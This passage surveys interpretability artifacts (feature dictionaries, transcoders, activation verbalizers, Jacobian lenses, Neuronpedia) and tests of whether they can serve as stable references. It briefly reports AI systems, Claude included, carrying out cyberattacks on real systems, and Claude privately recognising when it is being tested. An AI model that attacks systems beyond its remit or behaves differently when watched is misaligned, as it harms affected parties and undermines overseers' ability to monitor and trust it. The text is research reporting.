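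Users can also spot some errors in the structure of the reference. If people have two slightly different copies of a stretch but the reference has only one, reads from both copies map to the same place. Almost everyone then seems to have inherited a different letter from each parent, which would be very unlikely for a real variant. *An Icelandic pangenome reference* (2026) estimates that about 9 million letters of GRCh38 are wrongly duplicated or merged. *FixItFelix* (2023) offers a way to fix such errors in an existing analysis. In *T2T-CHM13 improves read mapping and detection of clinically relevant genetic variation* (2025), Schmitz, Ameur and Johansson moved 1,000 Swedish genomes to the gapless reference, and the share of ambiguous reads went up. This was an improvement, because those reads could belong in more than one place and the older reference did not show it.

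Another option is to ignore results from unreliable regions. Li used hundreds of human genomes to identify regions where short reads work well. These regions cover 88.2 percent of GRCh38 and 96.3 percent of the disease-causing variants in a major database. Ignoring results from outside them removes many false reports, but a patient whose variant lies there gets no answer.

Laboratories can also use a better reference for one step and keep the old coordinates. For example, they place reads with the pangenome and report variants by their GRCh38 positions. Brain researchers do much the same. *Reading networks in children with dyslexia* describes fitting scans to a template made from the study's own participants and reporting the results in MNI coordinates.

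A statistical correction may sometimes be enough. Weng and colleagues measured how much the software had reshaped each child's brain by adding up the squares of the nine numbers that describe the stretching and skewing. An unchanged brain scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and one enlarged by 10 percent in every direction scores 3 × 1.1² = 3.63. The trained children averaged 4.24 with the adult template and 3.80 with the study's own template. When the researchers adjusted for each child's score, the difference between the groups became significant even with the adult template. In the Alzheimer's mice, measuring the signal relative to a different part of the brain removed most of the shift towards the template.

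Misplaced reads are much harder to correct than dropped ones. A laboratory can count the reads its software drops and try to assemble them, as Das and colleagues did, but a misplaced read looks like any other read that fits reasonably well. In Church's experiment, the software placed 70 percent of the reads from missing sequence. The team knew these placements were wrong only because they already had the missing sequence, so users of GRCh37 alone could not have detected the errors.

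Feature dictionaries for AI models can fail in both ways too. If no active feature accounts for part of an activation, that part remains as reconstruction error, which anyone with the files can measure, much as a laboratory can count dropped reads. But if the dictionary has no direction for a concept, the encoder may represent it with neighbouring features, and the reconstruction error may then be small even though the labels are wrong. The 70 percent figure applies only to DNA, but the experiment is a good reason to test dictionaries on inputs whose content researchers already know, as well as measuring reconstruction error.

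## The release record: which interpretability artifacts exist and how they are used

Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire have released material for studying the insides of language models. Most of it is for open-weight models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. The earlier releases are mainly feature dictionaries, while Anthropic's tools from 2026 translate activations into words.

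### Dictionaries for Gemma, Llama and Qwen

In 2024, Google DeepMind released the original Gemma Scope, the collection for Gemma 2 that Lieberum and colleagues described. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), researchers have since used the original collection to study hallucinations, identify secrets that a model knows and train safer models.

Its successor came out on 19 December 2025 and covers ten Gemma 3 models. These come in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base version, which continues a text, and a chat version. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of data while making the collection and trained over a trillion parameters. The company believes no AI lab has made a larger open release of interpretability tools.

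*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a guide by the team that made the release, lists its contents. Every layer of every model has autoencoders for the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to), the output of the attention step (which moves information between words) and the output of the MLP step (which processes each word separately). Every layer also has transcoders. For any layer, users can choose a dictionary of about 16,000 or 262,000 features. The team trained a wider range of sizes, up to a million features, for four layers in each model, and it recommends these layers for most purposes other than circuit tracing. This recommendation may steer research towards a few layers, even though the release covers all of them.

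The documentation contains slips that matter in a reference. The guide shows features from layer 53 of the 27-billion-parameter chat model but attributes them to the 270-million-parameter one, which has far fewer layers. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model describes one of its folders as dictionaries for the smallest base model. The wrong descriptions are probably text left over from other pages, and most users would notice them because a dictionary for one model size does not fit the activations of another. A mix-up between the base and chat versions of the same size would be harder to catch because their activations have the same number of entries.

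Goodfire's release is much narrower. In January 2025, Goodfire released one dictionary for each of two Meta models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*), at layer 19 of the smaller model and layer 50 of the larger one. The larger model has 80 layers, so anyone studying the other 79 has to train more dictionaries. Goodfire was already using both dictionaries in Ember, its interpretability service.

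Alibaba's Qwen Team describes its collection of 544 dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The collection has two dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, which range from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Six of the seven are base models, so the collection is less useful than Gemma Scope 2 to someone studying how chatbots behave. Alibaba Cloud reports that the team trained the dictionaries on half a billion tokens from the models' own training data. Outsiders don't have that data, so they can't retrain the dictionaries exactly or make matching ones for other Qwen models.

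The Qwen Team presents its dictionaries mainly as tools for developing models. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the active features by strength and found one, number 6159, that responded to Chinese. They suppressed it by subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction from the model's activation, and the Chinese disappeared from the answer. The team selected this single example, but it shows why a company might make dictionaries for its own use and release them afterwards. The team also used features to find toxic text and to train models to switch languages less often.

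### Circuits in open models

Anthropic first made attribution graphs, which trace the steps behind one output, for Claude. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library that makes such graphs for open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The user chooses a model and a set of transcoders and types a prompt, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the library produces the graph.

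1. It takes the model's most likely next tokens, up to ten, or fewer if they already cover 95 percent of the probability.
2. It calculates how strongly each active feature contributes to those tokens and to the other features.
3. It removes the weakest contributions, and the user labels the remaining features and groups them.
4. The user sets a feature to a new value and checks whether the model's output changes as expected.

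Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open software. One of their examples sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5. These layer and feature numbers identify the feature only within one set of transcoders for one small Gemma model.

The library doesn't train transcoders, and a useful graph generally needs at least one for every layer. Goodfire's two dictionaries are therefore not enough, and Qwen-Scope contains autoencoders instead of transcoders. In January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced a version of the library that accepts any model in a widely used software format. In practice, researchers can still use it only on models for which someone has trained a complete set of transcoders. Complete sets like Gemma Scope 2's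 are therefore more valuable than their feature counts suggest.

### Translating activations into words

A natural language autoencoder consists of two altered copies of a model. One describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* on 7 May 2026, along with code and trained versions for several open-weight models.

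Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure accuracy with the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared rebuilding error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 1 and the average rebuilding error is 0.25, the score is 0.75. kitft's download page, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, reports that the autoencoder for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B scores 0.752 on text like that used to train it. The score does not measure whether the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. The descriptions are still readable and usually right about the general theme, but they sometimes invent details.

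For every word in a model's vocabulary, the Jacobian lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Applying the lens to an activation gives a list of words, which can include concepts that the model is using but has not written. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026), Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

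Both methods provide names, so users don't have to label numbered features. A researcher can look up "spider" in any model that has a lens, while feature 3829 has no counterpart outside its own dictionary. Names are a weaker basis for comparing models than coordinates, though, because the pattern for "spider" may do different things in different models. A lens is also limited to what a single word can express.

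Fitting the lens takes so little computing that amateurs can do it. *jspace-lenses* describes one fitted overnight on a laptop for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 40 prompts at about nine minutes each, or about six hours in total. Natural language autoencoders take more computing, because training one means training two copies of the model, but outsiders have made those too. *NLA Activation Verbalizer*, by anicka, offers one for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles all 36 layers. If anyone can remake an artifact in a night, a field is less likely to get stuck with a poor version of it, as geneticists got stuck with build 37.

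People who make their own versions still need a standard to check them against. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four wrong attempts caused by misread conventions, such as whether "layer 20" means the activations entering or leaving that layer. Every wrong version produced plausible numbers, and only comparison with a published lens revealed the errors. This is one person's experience, but it is a clear case of a public artifact serving as a reference.

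The original lens averages measurements from many positions in many texts, giving them equal weight even though some are very noisy. In October 2026, Anthropic published a revision by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, the J++ lens, which sorts the activations into clusters, fits each cluster separately and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. Researchers can switch to it without changing the rest of their software, so it is easier to adopt than a new genome build. But its word lists can differ from the original's, so researchers need to state in their papers which version they used.

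### Neuronpedia

Researchers can explore most of these artifacts on Neuronpedia, a free website. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) recounts its history. Johnny Lin launched the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data from OpenAI. Players of a game on the site wrote more than 10,000 labels for neurons, and half of these labels scored higher than GPT-4's. The site's makers dropped the game in early 2024 to concentrate on serving researchers. At the time, they compared Neuronpedia with the internet platforms that had helped geneticists around the world work on the human genome.

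Neuronpedia grew quickly. *Announcing Neuronpedia* reported more than 600,000 feature pages in 2024. By March 2025, Lin counted over 60 million features from 11 models, with more than 50 million explanations. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues reported over 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2 alone. People can't have written more than a tiny share of the explanations, so nearly all of them come from language models. The 2024 announcement described the site's automatic explanations as "not currently amazing", but the models that write them have improved a great deal since.

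Lin made Neuronpedia's code and data public in March 2025, so a lab can run its own copy or take over the data if the site closes. By June 2026 other programmers had made 98 copies of the code on GitHub. Lin thanks the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for their support but doesn't give amounts. The site also depends on the labs whose artifacts it displays, since it built its recent demonstrations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

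On 31 August 2026, Lin released the software that runs the site's experiments (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026). It defines 34 standard points where a researcher can read or change a model's activations, and gives them the same names in every type of model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. This is the nearest thing in the field to a shared coordinate system. Like the Montreal brain template, it fixes positions but not what is found at them. The template also aligns the contents across brains, but the software does not align them across models, so the same point in two models may hold quite different information.

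The engine's makers checked it on more than 50 models by comparing its results with those of other programs, and they found and helped fix errors in some of the others. Such errors could have gone unnoticed and affected published findings, because a program still returns numbers when it reads from slightly the wrong place.

Neuronpedia can display fewer dictionaries than a lab has released. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) list the 3 Qwen-Scope dictionaries, out of 544, that they added in May: layer 11 of one model, layer 15 of another and layer 31 of a third. Neuronpedia's *qwen3.5-9b* page offers layer 15. Alibaba's other dictionaries are free to download, but a researcher who uses them has to produce the examples and labels. The streetlight effect may therefore depend as much on which dictionaries a popular website displays as on which ones a lab releases.

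### Which models are covered

| Release | Date | Models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | Gemma 2 | Several dictionaries per location |
| Goodfire's dictionaries | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One layer each |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Ten Gemma 3 models, up to 27B | Every layer |
| Qwen-Scope | April 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35B | Every layer |
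| Natural language autoencoders | May 2026 | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | One layer each |
| Jacobian lenses on Neuronpedia | July 2026 | 36 models, up to 70B | Multiple layers |

Most of this material is for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen model families. Outsiders have added dictionaries or lenses for a few others, such as Olmo and DeepSeek. In July 2026 Neuronpedia asked people to contribute more lenses, especially for larger models and other families.

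Complete sets of dictionaries also lag behind the models. Google had released Gemma 4 by the summer of 2026, but Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3. Lenses can be released sooner, and solarkyle's *jspace lenses* includes them for Gemma 4 as well as Qwen models.

The licences vary. The Qwen2.5 autoencoder and Anthropic's code for the Jacobian lens have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change them, even commercially. Neuronpedia's ready-made lenses have the similarly permissive MIT licence. solarkyle's Gemma lenses fall under Google's terms for Gemma because they derive from the model's parameters. Qwen-Scope has Qwen's own licence. Goodfire and Google DeepMind didn't mention a licence in the posts announcing their dictionaries, so users have to look for the terms elsewhere.

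### What outsiders can examine of closed models

None of these releases covers a lab's strongest closed models. Google DeepMind made dictionaries for Gemma, not Gemini. Anthropic developed its natural language autoencoders on Claude but released versions for models by Alibaba, Google and Meta.

The reasons for this are technical as well as commercial. A dictionary is nearly useless without the model's parameters. Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model, so publishing one for Claude would mean publishing altered copies of much of Claude. A company could instead let outsiders send text to its servers and receive the autoencoder's descriptions, as Neuronpedia does for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia allows each user 120 requests an hour, for up to 16 tokens each, which is enough to explore short passages.

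For closed models, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company reports. On 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic found signs that Claude privately recognised it was being tested. It found such signs in less than 1 percent of real conversations whose users had opted in to training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also provide annotated transcripts, where readers can click on a word to read the description of its activation. Readers can use these to judge the chosen examples, but not to look for counterexamples or recalculate the 26 percent.

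Outsiders can also repeat an experiment on an open-weight model, though a failure to reproduce the result is hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 plans a rhyme before it writes the line. Andy Xu trained an autoencoder for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found the autoencoder surprisingly workable for simple concepts but could not reproduce the poetry result with it. The small model may not plan its rhymes, or the autoencoder may not be good enough to detect the planning.

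### What download counts show

Anthropic's researchers put the natural language autoencoders on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Each comes as two files: the verbalizer writes the description, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it. kitft, in *NLA Models*, showed these monthly downloads in late June 2026:

| Model | Verbalizer | Reconstructor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,450 | 1,530 |
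| Gemma 3 12B | 360 | 131 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 660 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 32 |

The smallest model accounts for 69 percent of the verbalizer downloads, probably in part because the larger ones cost more to run. Another likely reason is that researchers can use the autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia without downloading anything, while the one for Qwen2.5 was not available there in May. Downloads therefore understate the use of the two largest models.

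The figures are also unstable. A month later, according to kitft's updated page, monthly downloads had risen to 646 for the Llama verbalizer and fallen to 361 for the Gemma 3 27B verbalizer and 1,912 for the Qwen verbalizer. Qwen's lead over Llama had shrunk from 27-fold to 3-fold. A single group repeatedly loading the same file onto new machines could cause a swing of this size.

The ratio between the two columns may be more informative. A user needs the reconstructor to measure how much of an activation a description captures. Gemma 3 27B had 12 verbalizer downloads for every reconstructor download, which suggests that many people read the descriptions without checking them this way. They may check them in other ways, such as changing the prompt.

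Download counts don't show whether an artifact led to any research, and Hugging Face doesn't track them for Neuronpedia's collection of lenses. A count of interpretability papers on each model would be better evidence, and the staggered release dates make a natural experiment possible. For example, Alibaba released dictionaries for Qwen3 8B but not for Qwen3 14B, so researchers could compare how much the number of interpretability papers on each model grew after the release, as economists did with citations to engineered mice.

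The researchers would have to check earlier trends. They would also have to account for the 14B model's own artifacts, because Lin and Chanin added a third-party dictionary for its layer 20 to Neuronpedia in the same month as the Qwen-Scope dictionaries. The study would also need a rule for which papers count, since many papers only prompt a model and never examine its activations.

Comparing layers could separate the effect of releasing a dictionary from the effect of displaying it on a website. Qwen3.5 9B has dictionaries for all 32 layers, but Neuronpedia added only the one for layer 15. Layers 14 and 16 should be almost as informative, so if papers on this model used layer 15 far more often, the most likely reason would be that Neuronpedia displays it.

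### Changes of direction at the labs

The labs that made these artifacts have since changed what they work on. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. They now try to solve problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI, and judge their progress by experiment. Nanda's first example of influential work, in a talk the next day called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, was an Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested.

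Less than three weeks later, the team released Gemma Scope 2, the largest set of dictionaries from any lab. In the announcement, they wrote that they had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders but hoped the collection would still be useful to others. That change in priorities gives the team less reason to improve the dictionaries or make a set for Gemma 4. It doesn't make the existing dictionaries worse, and the team may have been in a good position to judge their limits.

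Anthropic's interpretability team changed course a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real systems, and Anthropic wants to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Lindsey adds that tools which turn activations into text now support Anthropic's monitoring of its deployed models, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

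An investigator who wants to know why Claude attacked a computer system needs a tool that works on the current Claude now, and a numbered list of features that stays the same for ten years would help little. The two companies' new priorities therefore favour methods that researchers can quickly refit to each new model, such as the Jacobian lens, over large collections that describe one model in detail. Outsiders who want a stable reference may have to maintain it with little help from either team.

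Some releases are returning to an older unit, the neuron. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from the community. Like the car detector in InceptionV1, each of these neurons has an address that doesn't depend on any dictionary.

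## Controlled tests: can a feature dictionary serve as a reference?

A reference that a whole field relies on has to meet four requirements. Someone who rebuilds it from the same material should get the same result. Its units should not depend on arbitrary choices. It should cover what its users care about. Findings based on it should also hold for related cases, such as another person's genome or a newer model. Biological references meet these requirements unevenly. A laboratory that sequenced RP11's DNA again would get nearly the same letters, but two anatomists who divide the same cortex often draw different borders.

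Feature dictionaries are easier to test than brain atlases, because researchers can train many of them on one unchanging network and compare the results.

### Rebuilding a dictionary from a new random start

A number called the seed determines the random values in an autoencoder's matrices at the start of training. The seed has nothing to do with the model under study, so if a dictionary lists the model's own concepts, a new seed should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer's MLP step in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both used the same text in the same order, and only the seed differed.

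Feature numbers don't carry over from one dictionary to another, so Paulo and Belrose had to match the features up.

1. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.
2. An algorithm paired each feature with exactly one counterpart so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's.
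3. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their features. In a larger test on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the share was 30 percent. Few unrelated pairs would reach a similarity of 0.7 by accident. That similarity corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles.

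Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The algorithm had paired it with a feature that responded to fragments inside longer words. Even with nine dictionaries to compare, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. A lab that publishes a single dictionary therefore probably omits many features that training with another seed would have found. Dictionaries overlapped more when they were trained longer and less when they were larger.

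The autoencoder's design also matters, although researchers disagree about how. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the highest scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found this design less stable than an older one that penalises activity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, where TopK dictionaries were among the most consistent they tested, scoring about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. They argue that researchers should report a consistency score for every dictionary, because otherwise researchers have to relabel the features after each retraining.

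The 0.80 is the average similarity of the matched pairs, while the 42 percent is the share of features that match, so the two aren't comparable. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair passes the 0.7 rule, if all have a similarity of 0.8, or that only half do, if half have a similarity of 1 and half 0.6. Song and colleagues also trained dictionaries half the size, at a different location in the network, and picked the settings that gave each design its highest consistency. Their result is better evidence of what a lab could achieve by aiming for consistency than of what existing releases have achieved.

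Song and colleagues also found that rare features were less stable. The average similarity was 0.96 for the features that were active most often and 0.51 for the rarest.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, with more encouraging results. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in another run, which averaged about 0.75. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few were in between. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

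The unstable features from different runs divided the activation space differently but covered much the same region of it, so they were not just noise.

Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief tuning, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. This approach resembles the consensus genome that Ballouz and colleagues proposed, and it seems the most practical way to make a dictionary that other laboratories could reproduce. However, it would work best for common concepts. Someone looking for signs of a rare behaviour, such as deception, may need the features that don't reappear, even though their average effect on GPT-2's predictions is small.

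Users of a public release usually can't check its stability without training more dictionaries. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope. The shared seed could also make features in neighbouring layers look more alike.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary could divide the model's concepts arbitrarily. Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has one broad feature. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for words that start with L, while *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports two such features in a Gemma Scope dictionary, number 7112 for a lower-case l and number 7657 for a capital L. This does little harm as long as users know about both features. Brain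 atlases differ similarly in their level of detail.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, feature 6510 seems to respond to words that start with S. It responds to most of them but not to "short", although the model can spell the word. Feature 1085 responds to "short" and also encodes that the word starts with S. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from feature 1085, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

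The penalty on active features explains why training produces this. Suppose each active feature adds λ to the loss. With separate features for "starts with S" and "short", both are active on the word "short", which adds 2λ. If the direction for "short" includes some of "starts with S", that feature alone can reconstruct the same activation exactly and adds only λ. The autoencoder therefore has a lower loss if it silences the general feature whenever the specific one is active.

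A label such as "starts with S" will then look correct on almost every example a person checks but fail on exceptions nobody would predict. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing a dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. They point out that this is especially worrying for features meant to detect bias or deception, because these must catch every case.

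In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether a dictionary's features form a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. To test for completeness, they inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information and was now counting it twice. Both happened often, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, and the larger ones used some of their extra features to repeat what the smaller ones already represented.

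Larger dictionaries can combine features as well as add detail. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary could have six features, with two active for a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though the network represents the six colours and shapes separately. To look for such combinations in real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

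This shows that features overlap in meaningful ways, but it doesn't show which level the model uses. GPT-2 may well represent Einstein as a single unit in some of its computations. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Bohland and colleagues gave similar advice about the borders in brain atlases.

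A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduces both absorption and unwanted combinations. It contains several dictionaries nested inside one another, and each smaller one has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. A general feature in a small dictionary therefore can't easily leave gaps for specific features in a larger one to fill.

### Detecting harmful requests with a dictionary

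In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries help with a practical task, detecting when a user asks a Gemma 2 chat model for something harmful. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples. They expected features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, while a few meaningful features might capture only the harmful intent.

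They trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful test prompts contained new jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless ones looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful prompt in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector using a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations, and it too did worse on the new prompts. This is the most direct evidence about coverage, because it suggests the dictionary had discarded information the task needed.

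They suggest that the dictionary may have failed to learn a concept that the model has, or that the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case the probe combined many concepts. Either way, someone who wanted a detector would have done better without the dictionary. This result and similar ones from other groups led the team to shift away from research on sparse autoencoders.

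Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that such tests measure the wrong benefit. They accept that dictionaries may be less effective for acting on a known concept, but argue that they are especially good at finding unknown ones. The distinction is sensible because nobody can label examples of a problem they haven't thought of. Google DeepMind's experience partly supports it. The team learned from the features that its harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before running the comparison.

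However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without a dictionary could identify accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well as methods with one. Smith and colleagues think they could probably have found the formatting problem without a dictionary, given more time. Dictionaries may therefore be a convenient way to discover problems, but not the only one.

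Anthropic uses feature dictionaries for discovery. Its researchers usually start with a worrying transcript and look for important active features, which they can then use to monitor other transcripts. This is difficult in practice because even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations to interpret. In June 2026 the company described a version that averages the activations over a whole turn of conversation.

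In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from an ordinary dictionary concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest from the averaged one concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A Claude model preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But it picked the right turn from ten candidates only 74 percent of the time with averaged features, versus 95 percent with ordinary ones.

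### Scores that partly random dictionaries can match

Researchers can't check a language model's dictionary against a list of the model's true features, because no such list exists. For a long time, many judged a dictionary mainly by how accurately it reconstructed the model's activations with few active features. *SAEBench* (2025) provides a broader set of tests. One measures whether a few features can detect a concept such as a person's profession. In another, a language model writes a label for a feature, and a second model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active.

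High scores on these tests are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the parameters of Pythia models with random numbers and trained dictionaries on the randomized models. In many cases, the labels predicted feature activity about as well for these models, which had learned nothing, as for the trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models than in larger ones.

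One possible reason is that text already contains patterns that a dictionary can find. Most words are rare, and a random network may preserve the differences between them, so a dictionary can learn a feature for a particular word, and that feature can be labeled accurately. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the standard scores did not reflect. Features in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

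Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made a similar check from the other side in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the trained language model but restricted what the dictionary could learn. In one version the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another they could move only a limited distance. In a third, the encoder stayed random. These partly random dictionaries scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

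| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This suggests that a dictionary can pass the standard tests without having found the model's own features. It doesn't prove that trained features are meaningless, because the features in the version with limited movement could still learn a good deal. That version kept each direction at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to the start.

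Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many each design recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71 percent of the variation. Three, including the Matryoshka design, recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, while TopK recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The test is hard because it packs 3,200 random directions into only 100 dimensions, where they overlap more than in a real language model. Even so, it shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features that produced them.

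The tests are also noisy. Chanin (2026) examined six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two. One measures whether removing certain features disrupts detection of one concept but not others. The other measures whether removing features corrects a biased classifier, such as one that has learned to associate doctors with men. At some standard settings, scores on both fell as the dictionaries were trained more.

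The most reliable test used 113 datasets to check how well features detect concepts. But even with this test, it was hard to distinguish similar versions of one design. When Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each, a different version came first for each seed on many of the scores. A small improvement reported from one training run may therefore be due only to a lucky seed, which makes it hard to judge how much newer designs have improved.

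### Moving a dictionary to other data and models

A company that fine-tunes a model, for example to turn it into a chatbot, would save a lot of work if the original model's dictionary still worked. The original Gemma Scope included dictionaries for chat models, but Google DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with none of the models' own replies. Smith and colleagues suspected that this had hurt the dictionaries' performance in their test of harmful requests. They tried training new dictionaries on conversations and fine-tuning the existing ones. Both worked about equally well, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between the dictionaries and the linear probe.

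Fine-tuning a dictionary trained on ordinary text produced features that were slightly easier to label than those produced by starting from one of the original chat dictionaries. An old dictionary can therefore be a good starting point for a new one. But fine-tuning can change what the features respond to, so users can't assume that the old labels still hold.

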